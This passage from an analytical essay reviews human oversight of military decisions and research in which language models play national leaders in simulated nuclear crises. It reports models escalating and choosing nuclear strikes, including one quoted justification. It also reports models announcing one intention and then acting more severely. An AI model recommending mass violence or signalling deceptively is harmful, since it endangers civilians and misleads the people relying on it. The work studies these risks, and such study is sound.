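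On the submarine B-59, Savitsky was angry and exhausted when he drew the wrong conclusion from real explosions, while Arkhipov apparently judged correctly that the Americans were signalling. Emotion created the danger, and a calmer reading of the evidence removed it. Because no machine had reported an attack, the case supports requiring a second person's agreement more than it supports putting a person in charge of a machine.

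The story also rests on weak evidence. Its main source is Vadim Orlov, a communications officer on board, whose account appeared about forty years later. Orlov said that Savitsky calmed down after consulting both Arkhipov and the political officer. Accounts differ on whether the crisis happened under water or after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft had fired their guns nearby. Other submariners have doubted that Savitsky meant to fire, and it is unclear whose permission he needed. Arkhipov may well have prevented a nuclear attack, but the evidence does not prove it.

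### When the people were wrong

People have also attacked by mistake when the data were good. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Kania writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a military jet and that the crew trusted it too much to object. The US Navy's inquiry, however, blamed the people more than the system. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them and had sent a military code.

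The recordings are a good reason to prefer the Navy's account to Kania's, although both describe the display as hard to use. Aegis showed altitude as a number and did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to compare successive readings while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One operator may also have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. The inquiry thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part. Once the crew expected an attack, they read later information as confirming it, which is a bias in the sense defined earlier.

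The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The captain was allowed to fire if he believed that his ship was in danger, and the airliner had not answered radio warnings. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy had removed the Stark's captain for failing to defend it, which gave other officers a reason to risk firing on a false alarm rather than miss a real attack.

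An automatic system might not have fired if its designers had programmed it to spare aircraft that were climbing and sending civilian codes. But they might instead have programmed it to fire at any aircraft that approached a ship in combat and ignored the ship's warnings. The recordings show that the crew had the information to avoid the mistake, but they don't show which rules the Navy would have given a machine.

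During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of American Patriot air-defence batteries followed the system when it was wrong. The batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Kania attributes the shootings to naive trust in a complex, highly automated system and to poorly prepared operators.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and that the equipment meant to identify it as friendly was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought the system would probably have changed its classification if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing.

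The Patriot crew's decision was not obviously irrational, since they were following their training and hesitating over a real missile could have killed them. But unlike the officers at SAC, who could see data from the sensors, they had no independent evidence to check the classification against. They also had far less time than the 33 minutes it took to end the alert of 3 June 1980. A person's approval adds little when all they can do in the time available is repeat the machine's conclusion.

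### What the record leaves out

In these cases, people kept every false nuclear alarm from leading to an attack but failed to do so in both conventional cases. This may be partly because nuclear officers had more sensors, more colleagues and more steps between a warning and a launch. The difference may also come from selection bias, because a failure to stop a nuclear alarm could have started a war that left few people to investigate it, while a ship shooting down an airliner leads to an inquiry.

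The rate at which people stopped alarms that would otherwise have caused a nuclear war cannot, on its own, show how reliable they were. If the Cold War were repeated 1,000 times, with ten such alarms each time, and people had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each alarm, about 904 of the repetitions would avoid nuclear war (0.99 to the power of ten is about 0.904). If the chance were only 80 per cent, about 107 would. In both cases, historians in the surviving worlds would find ten alarms and ten successes. Philosophers disagree about whether those historians could treat their own survival as evidence that people were more reliable.

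The record is still useful despite this problem. A limited nuclear exchange would have left many people alive to record it, and none has occurred. Smaller failures also leave witnesses, so researchers can study how far each false alarm went before it ended. No alarm in Hart and Goldwater's count reached the level that involves the president, which is somewhat reassuring. It is less reassuring that an aircraft took off on 3 June after NORAD had declared everything clear.

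Missing records add to the uncertainty. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody recorded false data produced by the warning system's own computers and communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate that such errors happened two or three times a year. Podvig says there are virtually no documents on Soviet accidents, though he is fairly confident that the most serious accidents are known.

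The nuclear record also contains no real attacks. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right about all 147 possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's count. The record therefore shows that people can avoid acting on false alarms, but not that they can tell false alarms from real attacks. The senators themselves worried about this, asking whether officers distracted by stray data could have dealt with a genuine attack that followed it.

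A well-known case from conventional warfare shows a person dismissing a true warning. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two soldiers at an American radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned the information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler told them not to worry. He knew that American bombers were due from California, and the radar was new and its operators inexperienced. Like Petrov, he used background knowledge to dismiss a report from an unproven system, but the aircraft were Japanese, on their way to bomb Pearl Harbor.

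## Do people overrule a machine when they should?

Lieutenant Tyler dismissed a correct radar report, and the Patriot crews accepted an incorrect classification. Anyone who reviews a machine's output can make either mistake. A right to refuse protects nobody if the reviewer never uses it, or uses it only when the machine is correct. Psychologists call accepting a machine's output too readily automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is known to be more reliable.

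### Why people defer

Automation bias usually begins with less checking. Someone who has seen a system give the right answer 500 times learns that checking it is a waste of effort, which is reasonable until the system fails. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude that improving a system can make people worse at reviewing it.

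The errors take two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by treating a false alarm as an attack. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example when it missed a real attack. The main military experiments measure only errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a machine fails to detect an attack.

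People also base their confidence on the information in front of them. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information they have and ignore what is missing. A list of threats on a screen is easy to see, but someone has to look for the evidence against it. Time pressure makes this worse because this search is slow, deliberate work, which people tend to drop first when they are rushed.

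Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to overrule a machine. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, predict that officers who depend on AI will become worse at thinking critically, but did not measure this. The prediction is plausible because someone who mostly approves a machine's conclusions gets little practice at reaching their own.

The last cause is blame. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides a system can expect personal blame, whereas one who wrongly accepts its advice can blame the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer's penalty is 10 for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong acceptance. If she thinks the machine is wrong with probability p, her expected penalty is 10 × (1 − p) for overriding it and 2 × p for accepting its advice. Overriding is better for her only if p is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. She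 may therefore approve a conclusion she thinks is probably wrong without being biased or irrational. Training her to think more carefully would not help unless her superiors also changed what they punish.

### Losing faith after one mistake

The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey made algorithm aversion widely known in 2015. They asked people to bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

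One mistake is often poor evidence against a system. If software is right 95 per cent of the time and an analyst 80 per cent, one error by the software is no reason to switch to the analyst. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research showing that distrust of AI grows after a failure even when the system is normally very reliable. An officer may therefore trust a system too much before its first visible error and too little afterwards.

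Writers can disagree about which error occurred even in a well-documented case. Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes shooting as a case of algorithm aversion, the opposite of Kania's explanation.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest military experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

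Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these rates don't measure how often people relied on AI wrongly.

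In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the public group in 9 per cent. These seem to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right. When they considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public group about 18 per cent.

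The gap is encouraging, but training may not explain it. West Point selects its cadets, and chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, and guessing would have scored 50 per cent. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested one.

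Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than deference. This figure is probably much too high. They counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it, so someone who answered correctly at first and kept that answer when the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Their total of 516 such rounds for the cadets supports this reading, because it is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524), and the AI must have agreed with them in many of those.

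### Deciding whether to fire

People deferred much more in an experiment where they could not check the advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to imagine controlling an armed drone. In each of twelve rounds, eight images appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

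| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3 per cent | 67.3 per cent |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8 per cent | 41.3 per cent |

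The robot's agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement, but participants who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants still changed their minds 65 per cent of the time when a machine that displayed its answer in a text box disagreed with them.

Participants showed some sign of the reluctance to kill that Wilson values. Those who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. This reduced their deference to the machine but was far from enough to prevent it.

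The results of the two tasks most likely differed because people judging aircraft could look again at the wings and tail, while the drone operators had only a fading memory of what they had seen. The drone operators in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, though nobody told them how either was doing. Deferring to a more capable partner is reasonable, but they were wrong to assume without evidence that the robot was more capable. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting, so the percentages should not be applied to drone crews. The task does resemble the position of a leader who is told that missiles are coming and has no sensor data to look at.

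People may give way to a human adviser as readily as to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians, with six million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with four million. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers, 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human. When the cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

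The dilemma has no agreed answer, so none of these cadets can be shown to have made an error. Some may have changed their answers because they were asked to reconsider, as Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered again without advice. Still, the result counts against Weizenbaum's hope that people would keep questions of value for their own judgement. It also suggests that a bad human adviser could do as much harm to one leader as a bad machine. But human advisers often disagree with each other, whereas a government might give all of them the same software.

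### Are people and AI better together?

Supporters of human control often assume that a person and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together.

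Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary, so that they can compare different tasks. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a leader does when deciding whether to retaliate.

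The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73 per cent | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 per cent | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |

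Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. People who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject. If so, human review works best on tasks people already do well, and as AI improves, more human reviewers will go from improving decisions to making them worse. On average, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

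Nobody knows whether people or machines alone would make better decisions about going to war. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure, since a reviewer who makes many small mistakes may still be worth having if she stops one catastrophic one. The experiments also predate the current models. In more than 95 per cent of the cases, the AI gave its answer and the person made the final choice. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend trying to assign separate parts of the task to each in advance, but only three experiments did this. The average result of those three experiments was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

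### From volunteers to heads of state

Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the general public as participants partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not "elites working in the White House", identify aircraft. That is a fair defence for a question about radar operators, but it also implies that their results may not apply to presidents.

The closest evidence on senior decision-makers comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts, about using AI for strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged imaginary systems whose features varied at random, to show which features affected their answers. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. In *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko reported that service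 members generally doubted the merits of working with AI in a war against a major power.

These officers seem unlikely to approve whatever a machine produced, but they were describing their trust in imaginary systems, and people may behave differently with a real one. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a war game at the Army War College in July 2025, in which one team used a military system built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. Early on, the team asked it for a plan, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this about half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost because of the delay.

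In another exercise that month, Army strategists had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyber attack, and their proposal was far less aggressive than the system's first suggestion. Supporters of human control hope for this kind of result. But neither the strategists nor the software accounted for Taiwan, which the instructor thought was an important omission, so human review did not correct it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and two games cannot show how often either outcome occurs.

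A head of state also faces a different kind of question. An article from the US Army War College, *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that asking whether an AI system is reliable works reasonably well when the system classifies objects, but less well when it generates plans. A tester can count how often a system misidentifies aircraft as friendly or hostile, but a president cannot look up how often the blockades a system recommended have succeeded.

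Heads of state may also be more likely than the volunteers to reject advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who had got none right. Leaders tend to be confident whether or not their judgement is good, so they may ignore a machine's advice against war but cite its advice when it supports their view. This is a guess, because nobody has run such an experiment on heads of state. The officers and analysts who prepare their briefings are more like the people in the studies. If they defer to the software, the leader may mistake its conclusion for his staff's own judgement.

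### The chocolate factory

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), the second essay in their series, Hill and Gerras argue that human control will break down in fast wars even if people have better judgement than machines. The title refers to an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they miss in their mouths, clothes and hats. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

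Hill and Gerras expect something similar in war. More sensors and autonomous weapons will produce decisions faster than people can make them, and a backlog will form. People could ask for help, but everyone else will be overloaded too. They could give up, but military culture discourages it. So they will improvise, in ways that may include:

- **Bundling:** an officer approves forty strikes as one package without knowing much about each.
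- **Deferring:** she accepts the machine's recommendations without following the procedure for checking them.
- **Altering settings:** without permission, she lowers the priority of some decisions, reduces the information she sees or lets the machine handle more cases alone.

In each case the organisation can still claim to have a human in the loop, although the machine makes most of the decisions. Hill and Gerras think this is worse than openly giving the machine control, because the system's designers assumed that a person would be checking it.

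Their main real-world example is Israel's use of Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. They quote an officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Amoroso and colleagues cite anonymously sourced press reports that automation raised the output of Israel's targeting division from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence human commanders had chosen to accept.

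Even if the reports are accurate, they only partly support Hill and Gerras. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation, such as a missile's flight time, from pressure that commanders create by demanding more output. An army that creates the pressure itself can slow the work down or hire more reviewers. It cannot do this when an enemy's drones set the pace, the case that most concerns Hill and Gerras.

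A decision to start a war is usually much slower. Kennedy had 13 days in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and 17 days passed between Netanyahu's presentation at the White House and the bombing of Iran. A leader in that position faces one large question rather than a backlog, and can ask for a second opinion. But a president who approves a war plan also approves thousands of smaller judgements about targets and enemy forces that he never sees. Presidents did this long before AI, but AI changes how many of those judgements a person has examined before the plan reaches the president.

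The bottleneck argument applies better to wars that might start without a leader's decision. Suppose a naval commander's drones are shadowing a rival's, and she receives 200 requests a day for permission to respond to suspicious movements. If she lets the system handle the minor ones, it may return fire without human approval. She would then have transferred the decision to use force to a machine by changing a setting to clear her backlog, perhaps without her government knowing.

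After a nuclear warning, a president has a single decision to make under extreme time pressure, with nothing to bundle and no time to alter settings, so the main danger is deference to the machine. Some people hope that AI could detect launches sooner and leave more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system could occasionally report an attack that was not happening, so officers would have to check its output, which might use up the time saved. For example, if the software confirmed a launch four minutes sooner but officers needed six minutes to work out why it had reached that conclusion, the president would have two minutes less than without it. The checking might be quicker than that, since in June 1980 the command posts were able to reject false warnings without understanding the faulty chip that caused them.

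Hill and Gerras ask whether human control is worth the delay it causes. Their doubts are reasonable for a battle against swarms of drones, where a delay of seconds could mean losing a ship. A nuclear state whose submarines can retaliate after an attack has far less reason to match the machine's speed, because it loses much less by waiting and a mistaken launch could lead to its destruction.

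## How AI models choose in simulated crises

Waiting for a person to decide is worthwhile only if the machine would decide worse. Leaders start wars partly out of anger, fear and overconfidence, so a machine without those feelings might decide more calmly. Researchers have tested this mainly by having language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play a country's leader in a written game.

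*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) notes that when the US military first replaced human wargame players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use became more common. One proposed explanation is that the models lacked empathy and did not account for the non-material harms of war.

In a crisis game, researchers send a language model a written briefing that states which country it leads, what the country wants, what has happened so far and which actions are available. The model returns some reasoning and a choice. Another program applies the rules, works out the result and sends an updated briefing for the next turn. The model's choices are better evidence than its reasoning, which may not reveal what produced them.

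### The first tests

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each country could take up to three actions a day, from trade deals to a nuclear strike, and send any number of messages. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

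Researchers scored every action in the simulations, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. The models escalated early even when a simulation began without a conflict, and GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about one action in 500, and GPT-4-Base in about one in 14. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it."

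The escalation that Rivera and colleagues measured depends partly on their scoring. Posturing added 4 points and a step towards peace subtracted only 2, so a country that did one of each every day would count as escalating. The nuclear attacks are harder to attribute to the scoring. But the study had no human players, so its results cannot show whether people would have done better.

Lamparth and colleagues ran the same crisis game with human players and AI models. They recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules for when American forces could fire, including with a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and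 GPT-4o played separately, each writing a discussion among six imaginary advisers before choosing.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the new weapon select targets. After a de-escalatory first move, the probability of an aggressive second move was 65 per cent for the experts, 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The margin of error on the experts' figure runs from 50 to 78 per cent, so the gap with GPT-4 could be due to chance.

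The discussions differed more clearly. The imaginary advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to debate. None was like Tommy Thompson, who told Kennedy he was wrong. The models' choices did not change significantly when the briefing described all the advisers as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths.

The game had no correct answer, so it cannot show whether the experts or the models chose better. The models in both studies are also several generations old.

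### Making a model less aggressive

Other researchers have reused the game that Rivera and colleagues designed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts it to study legal and moral risks. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter use it to test whether ordinary users can restrain a model. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to control.

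A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33, or by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, and no country then used nuclear weapons. Telling it to balance the country's objectives against the risk of provoking rivals cut the score by 28 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation made little difference.

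Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but ten runs per setting with one small model are too little evidence for that. Their game also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well. A low temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is mild. If fewer than fifty words of instruction can make a model more peaceful, a government could probably make it more warlike just as easily.

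### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led opposing nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in disputes over territory.

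On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war.

The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one. That model was told about the accident, but its opponent was not. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

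The models' signals matched their actions about 70 per cent of the time overall. Claude's matched 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but once nuclear weapons were involved it usually did more than it had announced. Its opponents never adjusted, although the record they received showed the pattern. Gemini's signals matched its actions only half the time. It often described unpredictability as a deliberate strategy, much as Nixon did, and it won the fewest games.

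Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not, and the deadline made a large difference to the results. The wins below exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86 per cent of games | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64 per cent | Twice, both by accident |
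| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79 per cent | Once, by choice |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most under a deadline. Without one, it usually went no further than nuclear posturing, and its rivals took advantage of this. With a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the last turn, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

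Payne used deadlines only in particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change. Still, the result matters for any system meant to respond to attack warnings, because a real warning comes with a deadline. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines could have concluded that it escalates too little.

Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons against military targets, in 95 per cent of games. Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

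No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to yield, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin a state's reputation.

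The rules offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, and settling earned no reward. A trade of concessions like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis would have brought neither side closer to winning.

The rules did not force escalation, however. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Escalation therefore depended on the choice of model as well as the scoring.

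Payne also wonders whether the models lacked the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. If so, that would support Wilson's view that emotions can hold violence back, but Payne's experiment cannot test this because it had no frightened human players for comparison. The experiment does show that a player without known emotions can still be biased. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. Replacing a leader with a model may therefore exchange one bias for another that depends on the model.

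### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler test on a far larger scale. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They put each question to each of eight models five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

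The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, each model had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. A typical question described a crisis and asked what the country should do, and the scenario ended with the model's answer.

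The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their escalation answers. Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Gemini also chose not to escalate more often than any other model, so its average level of aggression would have been a poor guide to its most dangerous answers.

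Each model answered each escalation question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of questions. The share ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers set the temperature at 1 and shuffled the options each time, so a lower temperature would probably have produced more agreement. They had no human answers for comparison, and experts asked the same question five times might not be perfectly consistent either.

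Copies of one model can therefore disagree, as officers do, at least at this temperature setting. But the copies disagree because of chance and the order of the options, whereas an officer may refuse because she knows something her colleagues do not. Asking a model five times might show that its answer is unstable, but it would not supply missing information.

The models' answers also depended on which country they advised. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the share by about 8 percentage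 points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

Restraint in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects either. Claude, which never chose to use nuclear weapons, refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

### Why the results conflict

Payne found that models showed little reluctance to use nuclear weapons, whereas Jensen and colleagues found that models nearly always avoided using them. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games that included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If models had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, about 47 per cent of 31-choice games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹).

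Payne's count also seems to include some threats. His scale places a threat of strategic nuclear attack above the actual use of tactical weapons, so a model that made the threat without using tactical weapons would still count as having reached tactical use. Claude once described such a threat in its reasoning as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne's count includes accidents too, whereas the benchmark has none and counts threats separately from use.

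These differences in counting probably do not explain everything. At least 268 of the roughly 658 actions in Payne's tournament, about 41 per cent, were at the nuclear level, although that includes alerts and posturing. In a long contest, each side faces repeated provocations, and a losing side has more reason to gamble as the end approaches. The benchmark's models answered one question and were not shown the consequences.

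However, models do not always show restraint when asked only a single question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country with nuclear weapons. Each model chose the country's last move in a game against an opponent without them. The briefing said that the country's leaders expected to win, that a nuclear launch would win immediately and that the opponent could not retaliate. It did not mention civilians or morality. When prompted in English, GPT-5.2 chose to launch in all 30 runs of each scenario, even when its country was certain to win without launching.

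GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so different models cannot be the whole explanation.

| | Payne's tournament | The benchmark | Touchent's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 40 turns | One question | One move after nine fixed rounds |
| What the rules reward | More severe actions gain territory | No score | Launching wins at once |
| GPT-5.2's choices | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of games | Nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers | Nuclear launch in every English run |

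The most important difference is probably what the rules reward. GPT-5.2 mostly avoided nuclear use when it had nothing to gain, and launched every time when launching brought certain victory with no stated penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2's choices differed in much the same way between the benchmark and Touchent's game. People might also launch in what the prompt described as an academic game. Testing this explanation properly would require rerunning Payne's tournament with rules under which nuclear use harmed both sides by more than the territory was worth.

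Some models held back in Touchent's game. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English runs when its country was losing, but never when the two sides were level or its country was ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the sides were level and 40 per cent when its country was ahead. Sonnet's rates fell to 17 per cent and zero when the whole prompt was in Japanese.

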